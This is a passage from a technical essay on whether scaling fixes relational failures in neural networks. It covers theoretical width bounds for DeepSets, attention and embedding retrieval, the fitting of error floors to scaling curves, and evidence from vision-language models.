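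For larger scenes, this repair needs more than one number per object, because three red cubes add up to 3 and so does a single red sphere. The safest code has a separate slot for every combination of attributes and counts the objects in each slot. With three attributes of 50 values each, that takes 50³ = 125,000 slots, compared with 150 for the attributes alone. Multiplying short vectors entry by entry takes far less space, but different combinations then share entries, and a later stage has to separate them. The system must also multiply each object's vectors before summing across objects, because the sum no longer shows which attributes belonged to the same object.

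If position is one of the attributes, a repaired code contains everything needed to judge "left of". But each object is still added to the total separately, and a later stage has to work out the relation from that total. There is a precise, though disputed, answer to how wide the total must be for this to work.

### Encoding elements alone or in pairs

DeepSets, a design that Manzil Zaheer and others introduced in 2017, encodes every element of a set separately and adds up the results:

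f(X) = ρ( Σₙ φ(xₙ) )

The set X has N elements, and each element xₙ is a list of D numbers. In DeepSets, a network φ turns each element into L numbers, and a network ρ turns the sum of these outputs over all elements into an answer. The pairwise version, the relation network of Santoro and colleagues, replaces φ(xₙ) with φ(xₙ, xₘ) and sums over all pairs. In *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, Zweig and Bruna (2022) asked how large L, the width of the summed code, must be for DeepSets to match the pairwise version.

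Their argument is easiest to follow for sets of single numbers (D = 1), which they take to be complex numbers. It uses the power sums

pₖ = (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + x_Nᵏ) / √k

A smooth function of one number is a weighted sum of its powers, so each of the L entries in the summed code is a weighted combination of power sums, plus a constant. Under a suitable average over inputs, different products of power sums are uncorrelated, at least up to a certain degree. One can therefore study only the products of exactly two power sums and ignore everything else the network computes.

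Now arrange the network's coefficients for these products in a grid, with the coefficient of pₛpₜ in row s and column t, for s and t up to N/2. All of them come from multiplying the same L combinations with one another, so every row of the grid is a mixture of the same L rows. In the language of linear algebra, the grid has rank at most L. Zweig and Bruna chose this target:

g = (p₁² + p₂² + … + p²_{N/2}) / √N

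Its grid has equal entries along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is N/2. The best a grid of rank L can do is to match L of the N/2 diagonal entries, and it misses the rest:

error ≥ (N/2 − L) / (N/2) = 1 − 2L/N

The error is a mean squared error, scaled so that always outputting zero gives an error of 1. For a set of N = 8 numbers and L = N/4 = 2, the grid is four by four and the network can match two of the four entries, so the error is at least 1 − 4/8 = 1/2.

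A pairwise network can handle the same target with L = 1. Multiplying out pₜ² gives the sum of (xₙxₘ)ᵗ/t over all pairs of elements, so g is a sum over pairs, and φ only has to compute one function of the product xₙxₘ.

When each element is a single number, the gap is mild, because an L of N/2 is practical. The main theorem shows that the gap becomes exponential when elements have more than one number each. Zweig and Bruna construct a target that a pairwise network with L = 1 can approximate to any accuracy, using networks whose width grows only polynomially in N and D. DeepSets has an error of at least 1/12 on this target unless L reaches about exp(min(D, √N))/N², up to an unspecified constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, doubling both D and √N from 20 to 40 would raise the required L from about 3,000 to about 90 billion.

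This lower bound does not depend on the width or depth of φ and ρ. With a trillion parameters in each, the error would still be at least 1/12 if L stayed small. The claim that a larger model would fix the failure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which dimension grows. Scaling studies can easily miss this distinction. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that earlier scaling-law studies of search models kept the length of the final vector fixed, and it varies that length separately from model size.

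A serious objection to the theorem is that it covers only networks made of complex-analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point. That excludes the ReLU, a very common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, and even taking the real part of a complex number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, dropped the restriction and proved that DeepSets can then represent every continuous function of a set exactly with L no larger than N⁴D². For 20 elements of 20 numbers each, that bound is 64 million, while an older general guarantee based on polynomials requires about 138 billion.

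Their construction starts from the problem in the red cube and blue sphere example. If φ encodes colour and shape separately, ρ can recover the list of colours and the list of shapes but not which colour goes with which shape. So φ also encodes mixtures of the two. With the numbers used earlier, colour plus shape is 2 for the red cube and 5 for the blue sphere, against 3 for the blue cube and 4 for the red sphere. Both pairs add up to 7, but their squares add up to 29 and 25. Squaring a mixture brings in the product of colour and shape, which plain addition lacks.

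The reply removes the exponential gap in L but does not show that DeepSets is as good as the pairwise design in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may have to be very complex, and they did not study how complex, so some of the complexity could have moved from L to ρ. L also still matters. For sets of single numbers, earlier work that they cite had shown that L = N is enough and that any smaller L fails on some continuous function, with no analytic restriction.

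Both designs are universal approximators, meaning that with a large enough L each can come as close as one likes to any continuous function that ignores the order of the elements. By the definition above, DeepSets has no representational limit on such functions if L grows with everything else, but it can have one if L stays fixed.

The theorem is also weak evidence about everyday relations, because its target is an artificial polynomial. Some relational questions are easy for DeepSets, such as counting the pairs of objects with the same shape among squares and circles. The sum of φ over the objects only has to give the number of each shape (L = 2). With s squares and c circles, ρ then computes s(s − 1)/2 + c(c − 1)/2. Current models also work differently from DeepSets. Transformers let the elements interact in every layer instead of encoding each one once and adding up the results.

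### Pairs and triples in one attention layer

Items in the input, such as words or patches of an image, interact through attention. Each item gets a score against every other item, and the layer passes on an average of the items weighted by those scores. Since each score involves two items, attention is naturally suited to pairs. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares attention on two tasks that differ in arity. The input to both is a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network must mark every number that belongs to a pair in the list whose sum is a multiple of M. Match3 is the same task with triples.

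One attention unit, or "head", can do Match2 with only three numbers per item. It places each item's value x on a circle at the angle 2πx/M. The score for two items is proportional to the cosine of the sum of their angles, which is highest exactly when their values add up to a multiple of M. If the scores are scaled up enough, nearly all of an item's attention goes to its partners, or to a blank extra item if it has none.

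Match3 is out of reach for a single layer unless the layer grows with the list. Let m be the length of the vectors that a head compares, p the number of bits in each entry and H the number of heads. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer cannot compute Match3 for long lists if

m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

where c is a constant. The proof splits the input between two people who each hold a set and want to know whether the sets overlap. If a layer with small m × p × H could solve Match3, they could use it to find out while exchanging few bits, and a classical theorem rules that out. The bound holds even if the parts of the network that process single items are arbitrarily powerful, so here too parameters in the wrong place do not help.

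This bound probably does little to constrain real models, even for one layer. The largest version of GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer, with vectors of 128 numbers. Multiplying these by 16 bits per number gives about 197,000, while the model's input could hold only 2,048 items. The bound would matter for far longer inputs or far smaller layers.

Adding layers weakens the limit further. If two members of the triple must be neighbours in the list, two layers suffice, because the first can add up neighbours and the second can do Match2 on the results. Sanford and colleagues suspect that most practical triples, such as a subject, verb and object, break down into pairs in a similar way. They conjecture that unrestricted Match3 stays hard for any number of layers unless the network grows substantially with N, but offer only a heuristic argument. The theorem therefore does not show that a trained Transformer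 with dozens of layers must fail on relations among three objects. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model still more rounds of computation.

Attention that scores three items at a time can compute Match3 with a single unit, but its compute grows with N³, compared with N² for ordinary attention. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports a small experiment in which networks had to detect whether any triple in a list of 16 numbers matched. Ordinary attention consistently lagged behind two designs with three-way computation as training data and depth increased. All the networks had only about 1,000 parameters, so the result fits the theorem but does not show whether the gap would close at ordinary sizes.

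### How much one vector can hold

Search systems often have to judge a relation, whether a document answers a query, from a single vector for each. They compute the document vectors in advance and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a limit that depends only on the length of these vectors. Suppose that for every possible choice of k documents out of n, some query must return exactly those k, and that each of them must beat every other document by a score of at least 2γ. Then the vectors need a dimension d of at least

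d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof takes two queries that return different sets, a document A that only the first returns, and a document B that only the second returns. The first query must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the second must score B above A by at least 2γ, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. In d dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ vectors of length 1 can be that far apart from one another. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, returning every possible set of two documents therefore requires at least 12 dimensions. The minimum is 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The longest vectors in research systems have around 4,096 dimensions.

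The parameter count of the encoders does not appear in the formula. But the bound applies only if users might ask for every possible set, and *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It proves that a dimension proportional to k × log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a score gap about as large as unlimited dimensions would allow. For sets of two, going from a million documents to a billion raises the required dimension by only about half. If any gap will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, but the known construction is useless in practice because, for sets of two among a million documents, it guarantees a gap of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which rounding would wipe out. A claim that a vector is long enough must therefore also state the numerical precision.

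For comparisons among three items, such as whether A is nearer to B than to C, accuracy can drop sharply when the vectors have too few dimensions. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows that for some collections of such comparisons, vectors of a certain dimension can satisfy every comparison, but if the dimension is smaller by a constant factor, the best guarantee is the 50% that one can get by placing all the items on a line.

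Real systems can fail even when their vectors have enough dimensions for the task. Weller and colleagues built a test, LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two right answers. The embedding models they tried struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100. On a version with only 46 descriptions, the best of these models still placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in the top two. The models' vectors had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, and Weller and colleagues had found by direct optimization that 12 are enough for this small version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the descriptions and questions together instead of compressing each into a vector, answered every question correctly.

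Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found the same gap on ordinary search tasks. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to compute the best query vector for each question. These vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On a set of tasks that require reasoning, an encoder with 4 billion parameters retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. This does not prove that a compact encoder could do better, because there may be no simple rule that maps questions to good vectors.

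Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task to show that a solution can exist without a learner finding it. Each digit of the right document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network with one hidden layer can solve the task perfectly. But if a learner has access only to averages over the training data, the number of measurements it needs to do noticeably better than chance grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. This result applies to gradient descent on batches of examples under some conditions. A moderately larger network would not help such a learner, but a different learning method would, because a program that uses individual examples can find the keywords quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

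A single vector is also poorly suited to some relations. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, studied searches that combine m conditions, each of which a product can satisfy in several ways, such as "red or orange, and waterproof or quick-drying". They proved that for some such searches, a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with m to rank every relevant product above every irrelevant one. Systems that keep several vectors per item and match them individually need a total size that grows only in proportion to m⁶. The score here is a plain inner product, so no later stage can compensate for a narrow code, as a powerful ρ could in DeepSets.

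Even with m = 2, the proof requires each document to have about 772 million yes-or-no properties. The shopping benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built to go with it has only 400 attributes, so the theorem alone cannot explain the scores on that benchmark. The experiment is better evidence because multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-vector ones after further training on the task, and the gap remained in a model that learned both kinds of code together.

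### Does CLIP just add up attributes?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It is good at detecting that a picture contains something red and a cube, but often cannot tell whether "red cube and blue sphere" or "blue cube and red sphere" is the right caption. A sum of attribute vectors would fail in the same way, but this similarity alone does not show that CLIP has the limit proved above.

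Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) showed in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that attributes alone account for most of the variation in CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes, up to 84% for text and 71% for images. But a scene's vector is closer to a sum of *object* vectors, which contain more than the objects' attributes. A probe trained on the image vectors identified the objects, with the right colour on the right shape, 96% of the time. Subtracting the attribute part of each vector reduced probes' accuracy on the attributes from 94% to 5%, but probes still identified 85% of the objects. The vectors therefore contain information about which attributes belong together, and CLIP's design can express the function.

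CLIP seems to lack a regular rule for building an object's vector out of its attributes. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of attributes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors recovered the attributes more than 80% of the time in most conditions, but for image vectors they never recovered more than 20% of the objects. If each combination has its own arbitrary code, there is no reason to expect the image and text encoders' vectors to match for a combination the encoders have not learned together.

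The researchers then trained models of the same general kind from scratch, with about 20 million parameters in each encoder, and varied the share of all possible objects that appeared in training. Every test object was a new combination of attributes. With 400 possible objects, the models bound attributes accurately once they had trained on about half of them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. A formula containing products of attribute vectors, much like the multiplication repair above, described the successful models' codes well. Across about 500 models, those that fitted this formula better also generalized better.

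This comparison changed only the training data and kept model size the same, so CLIP's failure looks more like a skill that training did not find or reward than a representational limit. The experiment does not show whether a larger CLIP trained on its original kind of data would find the rule. The result also does not extend to relations between objects, because the experiment used synthetic scenes with at most two objects and tested only which attributes belonged together.

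## How to read scaling curves field by field

By definition, a representational limit keeps the error on a task above some positive number however large the model becomes. Nobody can train an endlessly large model, so researchers have to estimate that number from the sizes they have. They usually test several models from one family and fit a curve to their errors:

error = e∞ + A/N^α

N is the number of parameters. A/N^α is the part of the error that shrinks as the model grows, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. The error floor, e∞, is the error that remains as N grows without bound.

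### Where the floor comes from

The curve was first used to describe how well language models predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described the loss as proportional to 1/N^α, which would fall toward zero if the trend continued forever. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant, E, to give E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data. Huang and colleagues later started from this formula. E should equal the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty about the next word that even an ideal model would have.

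Loss on text has a floor because nobody can predict every word. An ideal model would correctly answer every question that has one right answer, so a high floor in the error rate on such questions needs another explanation. Even for text, the fitted floor seems to depend partly on the model's design. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher floor for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, than for models that write word by word. This is consistent with a limit of the design, but the two kinds of model also have different training objectives, so their losses may not be directly comparable.

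Each field needs its own curve. Suppose a test has ten fields of equal size, and the error falls to zero on nine of them but levels off at 0.30 on relative position. The overall error then levels off at 0.03, which is easy to miss.

A floor near zero suggests that the failure would shrink with scale. A representational limit would produce a high floor, but so can other causes. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect model will have an error of 5%. If every model in the family learned from the same amount of data, B/D^β is the same for all of them, and a fit against N alone adds it to the floor. If a developer attaches the same image encoder to every language model in a family, none of them can recover what the encoder discards, though a larger encoder might have kept it. A model that has learned nothing and guesses will level off at an error of 0.5 on two-way questions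 and 0.75 on four-way questions. The floor also includes errors from any skill that training fails to find at every size, so even a perfectly measured floor is only an upper bound on the error that the design makes unavoidable.

### Two curves that are hard to tell apart

Let n be the number of parameters divided by 10 million, and compare two invented curves:

no floor: error = 0.40 × n^−0.1

floor of 0.25: error = 0.25 + 0.15 × n^−0.3

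With 500 test questions, the standard error of an error rate in this range is about 0.02. The last column gives the gap between the curves divided by this standard error.

| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 0.25 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.252 | 0.288 | 1.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.200 | 0.269 | 3.4 |

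The test cannot distinguish the curves for models with up to 100 million parameters. It gives weak evidence of a difference at 1 billion and clear evidence only at 10 billion.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that one knows both curves in advance, when in fact one has to estimate A, α and e∞ from the same few points. The floorless curve 0.386 × n^−0.057 gives errors of 0.386, 0.339, 0.297 and 0.260 at the four sizes, all within 0.015 of the curve with a floor. So one cannot rule out a floor of zero by testing four models across a thousandfold range of sizes on 500 questions each. Yet at 10 trillion parameters, the floorless curve gives an error of 0.18 and the curve with a floor gives 0.25. With 10,000 questions per model, the standard error would fall to about 0.005, and the floorless curve would no longer fit.

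Even with a zero floor, error can fall slowly. With α = 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Going from 0.40 to 0.10 takes a million times as many, which here means 10 trillion.

### Floors in 26 vision-language models

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fits curves with floors to 26 models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL. Each model joins an image encoder to a language model with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks built from high-resolution images, with each image resized to several widths from 224 to 4,096 pixels. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, which the paper calls cells, and about 537,000 answers.

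Their curve has a second term for image detail:

error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

N counts only the language model's parameters, and R is the number of visual tokens, the pieces of the image passed to the language model. Zhao and colleagues call this the Separable Law because it adds the two terms. A version that multiplied them had 53% more squared error. Another version, with an extra term combining N and R, fitted 3% better but needed 21 more fitted constants. The Separable Law's errors had a standard deviation of 0.041, larger than the gap between the two invented curves at a billion parameters.

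In this law, e∞ is the error that remains when the language model and the number of visual tokens both grow without bound. If only the language model grows, the error approaches e∞ + B/R^β, with B/R^β calculated for the image size in use.

The benchmarks label their questions as perception or reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues fitted 25 curves to the perception subsets and 15 to the reasoning subsets. The mean floor was 0.073 for perception and 0.155 for reasoning, but the median was 0.001 for both, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The means differ because a minority of fits had high floors. The floor was at least 0.20 in 5 of the perception fits and 5 of the reasoning fits.

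An average can also approach zero while some questions stay wrong, so the researchers followed each question through each of the five model series. They called each of these 19,890 records a trajectory and averaged its accuracy over all model and image sizes. Accuracy was above 90% for 20.0% of trajectories, between 20% and 90% for 49.4%, and below 20% for 30.7%. Between the quarter of configurations with the least compute and the quarter with the most, the average probability that models assigned to the right option rose by only 0.014 in the lowest group, compared with 0.239 in the middle group. The lowest group's small average change combines gains of more than 0.05 in 32.1% of its trajectories with losses of more than 0.05 in 27.8%.

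Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe about a third of questions as wrong at every scale they tested. The average includes small images that may not show the necessary detail, and a question that only the largest models answer can still average below 20% and fall in the lowest group. Where they could check the highest-compute quarter separately, 85.3% of that group stayed below 20% there, but 6.6% reached at least 50%. A stricter rule, which required a low probability for the right answer at high compute and almost no change across the trajectory, selected 9.5% of trajectories, or 8.2% after correction for guessing.

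On these questions, the models seem to keep choosing particular wrong answers rather than guessing. When Zhao and colleagues sorted trajectories using half of the configurations, the lowest group's accuracy on the other half was only 7 to 9%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. A shared misperception or errors in the answer key could cause this.

### Attributes had a higher floor than spatial relations

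To compare skills across benchmarks, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each question by the skill it requires and by visual domain, such as indoor scenes or aerial photographs. They then fitted a floor to each of the 33 combinations with enough questions. These are the averages by skill:

| Skill | Mean floor |
|---|---|
| Attribute recognition | 0.432 |
| Counting | 0.250 |
| Scene reasoning | 0.228 |
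| Spatial relation | 0.213 |
| Object identification | 0.044 |
| Text reading | 0.001 |

If models were limited in representing relations but not attributes, we would expect the opposite order. But the table is only weak evidence against such a limit, because it does not correct for difficulty or guessing. The benchmark questions are about small details in large pictures, so naming the colour of a tiny object may be harder than judging which of two objects is on the left. If the spatial questions also have fewer answer options, guessing alone would lower their floor.

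The average spatial floor of 0.213 covers five domains that differ widely. The floor was 0.580 in pictures of people and surveillance scenes and 0.480 in other outdoor pictures, so the floors in aerial, driving and indoor pictures must be almost zero. For the aerial pictures, model size also had no effect in the fit (A = 0), so the low floor there comes entirely from extrapolating to more visual tokens and gives no reason to expect a larger language model to help.

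The speed of improvement suggests a clearer difference between objects and relations. One of the benchmarks, HR-Bench, separates questions about a single object from questions across several. In all five model series, α was lower for questions across objects (0.05 to 0.50) than for questions about single objects (0.19 to 1.10). Errors that involve several objects may therefore shrink too, but more slowly. This is not firmly established, because a low α and a high floor can fit the same data almost equally well, as in the invented example.

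Skill accounted for 36.67% of the variance in the 33 floors and visual domain for 7.84%, which leaves more than half unexplained. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled images, skill mattered more than domain in about 82% of the repetitions, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain.

### How firm are these floors?

Many estimates lie at the edge of the search range, which was 0.001 to 0.999 for floors and 0.05 to 10 for α and β. In the 20 main fits, one for each series and benchmark, twelve floors were at 0.001, and nine values of β and three of α were at 10. An estimate at the edge means either that a more extreme value would fit the data better or that the data don't determine the value. For InternVL, β is hard to estimate because the family's encoder produces nearly the same number of visual tokens at most image sizes.

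On TreeBench, a visual reasoning benchmark, the floors for the five series were 0.001, 0.06, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.50. For four of the five, the 95% interval ran from 0.001 to above 0.5, so the data are compatible both with a failure that disappears and with one that affects half the questions.

A floor can mean little without its α, as two InternVL versions show on MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of real-world scenes. InternVL2.5 had a floor of 0.001 and an α of 0.058, while InternVL3.5 had a floor of 0.46 and an α of 1.2. InternVL2.5 has the lower floor, but at its α, halving the part of the error that depends on size would take about 150,000 times as many parameters. The InternVL3.5 floor has a narrow 95% interval, from 0.44 to 0.48, but limiting α and β to at most 3 moved the estimate to 0.38, well outside that interval.

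The models within a series also differ in more than size. Zhao and colleagues note that larger ones may have a different image encoder, training data or training recipe. An improvement along the curve that seems to come from a larger language model could instead come from a better encoder.

### When the trend does not continue

Extrapolation assumes that the same smooth curve continues beyond the largest model. Zhao and colleagues ran a limited test of this by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its errors from the others. The predictions were typically off by 4.5 percentage points for sizes in the middle of the range and 7.4 points for the smallest and largest. Predicting a model ten times larger than the largest in the data is presumably harder.

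A sudden gain, like those Michaud and colleagues found on single tasks, breaks the trend. A curve fitted only to networks too small to learn the task would show a high floor, but the next larger network would fall below it.

Exact match can create the same illusion, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. If an answer has twenty parts with independent errors, and a model gets each part wrong 30%, 15%, 7.5% and 3.8% of the time at four increasing sizes, its exact-match errors are 0.999, 0.96, 0.79 and 0.54. Someone who saw only the first two sizes might infer a floor of about 0.95, although the error on each part had halved. Fitting the error on single parts avoids this problem, but some sudden gains can remain. The tasks of Michaud and colleagues had thresholds even though each answer was just "odd" or "even".

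Two training runs at the same model size can also end with different errors, because each starts from random parameter values and usually sees its examples in a random order. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) deals with this by averaging the loss over five runs before choosing how long to train each size. Developers generally release one model per size, so a bump in a model family's curve may reflect one lucky or unlucky run. Reducing this noise requires more training runs, because adding test questions does not affect it.

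An average over runs can also mislead for relational tasks. Ricci and colleagues found that some runs learned to judge sameness and others never rose above chance. If 60% of runs reach an error of 0.02 and the rest stay at 0.50, the average is 0.21. If the share of successful runs stays the same as networks grow, the average stays at 0.21 and looks like a floor, even though the design can solve the task. Reporting every run is therefore better than reporting only the mean.

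### Larger models that do worse

The curve with a floor can flatten but never rise, so it cannot describe inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes a 2022 competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $100,000 for an example with serious practical consequences. No entry won the first or second prize, but eleven won third prizes. The organisers identified four causes: models answered a similar task instead of the real one, picked up misleading patterns from examples in the prompt, imitated errors in their training data, or could not override patterns from that data when instructed to.

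In a study that the magazine describes, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested language models on a relation between words, using sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". Larger models were worse at predicting plausible endings after "few". Michaelov suspects that they had become better at associating squirrels with nuts, not worse at understanding "few". Models that handle images could go through a similar stage, in which they recognise "red" and "cube" more reliably and so accept any caption that mentions both.

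When other researchers tested still larger models, accuracy recovered on some of the prize tasks, making the curve of accuracy against size U-shaped. Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, cautioned that the recovery was limited to those tasks. A downward trend across three or four model sizes therefore predicts accuracy at the next size no better than a flat one does.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in 19 vision-language models from four families, using eight ordinary benchmarks with 29,386 questions. They compared every pair of models within each family on each subtask with at least 20 questions. They recorded a case of inverse scaling when the questions that only the smaller model got right outnumbered those that only the larger one got right by at least five. They found 375 cases among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

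Chance alone would produce many such cases. If two models are equally good and disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will lead by five or more about one time in six. Saxena and colleagues report that 133 of the 375 cases are significant at the usual 5% level without any correction. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Correcting for the 375 cases leaves 54. But the researchers selected those cases because the smaller model was ahead, so the fairer correction covers all 10,434 comparisons, and it leaves only 16. After the same correction, 2,478 comparisons significantly favour the larger model.

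Inverse scaling does occur on these benchmarks, but rarely. The largest reversal was on a jigsaw task, where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 30-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The 30-billion model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, so by that count it is the smaller one. However, a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion model. Inverse scaling appeared in all four model families on spatial reasoning across several images. It also appeared in three families on a subtask called "relation reasoning", but there the smaller model never led by more than nine questions, and none of these cases remains significant after the strict correction.

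Some of the most striking curves come from very small subtasks. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's score rose unevenly from 27.6% at 1 billion parameters to 62.1% at 38 billion, but fell back to 27.6% at 241 billion. On the same benchmark's larger set of 364 questions on this subject, no smaller InternVL3.5 model beat the largest by five or more questions, according to Saxena and colleagues' full list of cases.

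Errors in the answer keys also contribute. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong, and judged 15.7% of them ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When the team asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases. As with the models of Zhao and colleagues, models of different sizes in a family may differ in encoder and training, so these reversals do not show that extra parameters made the larger models worse.

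### A failure that moves

A third possibility, besides the failure shrinking or staying, is that a larger model solves the problems a smaller one could not but fails on bigger problems of the same kind.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found this pattern in five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. Problems had 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems at each length, and the models reasoned step by step before answering.

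Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items. If s is that number, and one leaves aside the level at which accuracy finally settles, then

accuracy ≈ exp(−s/ν)

The decay scale ν is the number of items at which accuracy has fallen to about 37%. For addition, it rose from 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, roughly in proportion to N^0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. On the other three tasks it also grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The simplified formula gives these accuracies for addition:

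| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 100 | 2% | 76% |
| 500 | 0% | 25% |

If a model has the same small chance of a slip at every item, its accuracy falls exponentially with list length, so the shape of the curve doesn't require a structural fault. The figures above correspond to a slip rate of about 3.8% per item in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest. A researcher who tested only lists of ten would conclude that scale nearly fixes the problem, while one who tested only lists of 500 would see two failing models and might suspect a structural fault.

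The developer made the five models by training smaller models on the outputs of the full DeepSeek-R1, but four started as Qwen models and the largest as a Llama model, so they are not quite one family. Some failures were also unrelated to the problem itself. On long bracket problems, the smaller models often gave no answer and scored near zero, while the larger ones approached the 50% expected from guessing.

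The number of items is also not the same as arity. Adding 500 numbers takes many steps, but each step combines only two things, the running total and the next number. Whether arity behaves like length is a separate question, which one can answer only by varying arity and model size together. In this invented example, each cell gives accuracy after correction for guessing, in per cent, for a small, a medium and a large model:

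| Arity | Failure shrinks | Failure moves | Failure stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 / 85 / 97 | 60 / 85 / 97 | 60 / 85 / 97 |
| 3 | 50 / 80 / 96 | 20 / 60 / 90 | 20 / 22 / 22 |
| 4 | 45 / 77 / 95 | 3 / 25 / 70 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

A test with only pairs gives the same results in all three cases. A test with only triples shows improvement in both the first and second columns, so it can't show that the second model family still does poorly on four objects. The test should hold the number of objects in the scene fixed while arity changes, then vary that number separately. Otherwise, a model that does poorly on crowded scenes could look like one that does poorly on triples. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues gives another reason to vary both, because a single attention layer can match pairs in a list of any length but must grow with the list to match triples.

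If the point of failure does move as the model grows, how fast it moves helps show what the model has learned. For addition, a model with 24 times as many parameters can handle lists about nine times as long. With the same growth, a network that stores templates for 24 kinds of object can handle only one more position, which in practice is as serious as a representational limit.

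## Evidence from images: relational failures that shrank and failures that stayed

Fitting a curve requires several sizes of one model, but most image studies compare models that also differ in other ways. Their results conflict. One group of models barely improved on relations across a hundredfold range of sizes, while in other models the failure disappeared within a single family. In nearly every case, something besides size also changed, and that change often explains the result better than size does.

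### Better classification, but little progress on relations

The best-known relational failure that stayed as models grew is in image-text matching models. Most of these work like CLIP, with one encoder for images and one for captions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Does Not Improve Relational Understanding* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models with up to 4.3 billion parameters and up to 12.8 billion training samples. It tested them on classifying ordinary photographs from ImageNet, unusual photographs and corrupted photographs, and on relations. In the relational tests, a model had to score the right caption for an image above a wrong one.

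Larger models and larger training sets improved all three kinds of classification but barely changed the relational scores. The largest model averaged 50.5% on relations and was near chance on many of the separate tests. NegCLIP, which has 86 million parameters, averaged 70.4%. It is an ordinary CLIP model trained further on captions paired with "hard negatives", wrong captions that closely resemble the right ones.

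The 59 models differed in many ways, so Al-Tahan and colleagues ran two controlled comparisons. One tested the effect of data by keeping the design and training objective fixed while the training set ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. Classification improved by 6.4% between 400 million and 2 billion samples and by another 1.6% between 2 billion and 12.8 billion, while most relational scores stayed near chance. The training sets came from three projects that selected their images differently, so quality varied along with quantity.

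To isolate the effect of size, they compared models trained with the same objective on about 400 million samples. These models range only from 38 million to 420 million parameters, so the control is weaker than the headline figure of 4.3 billion suggests. The counts also appear to cover only the image encoder. If the text encoder loses the difference between "a horse on a cart" and "a cart on a horse", enlarging the image encoder will not recover it.

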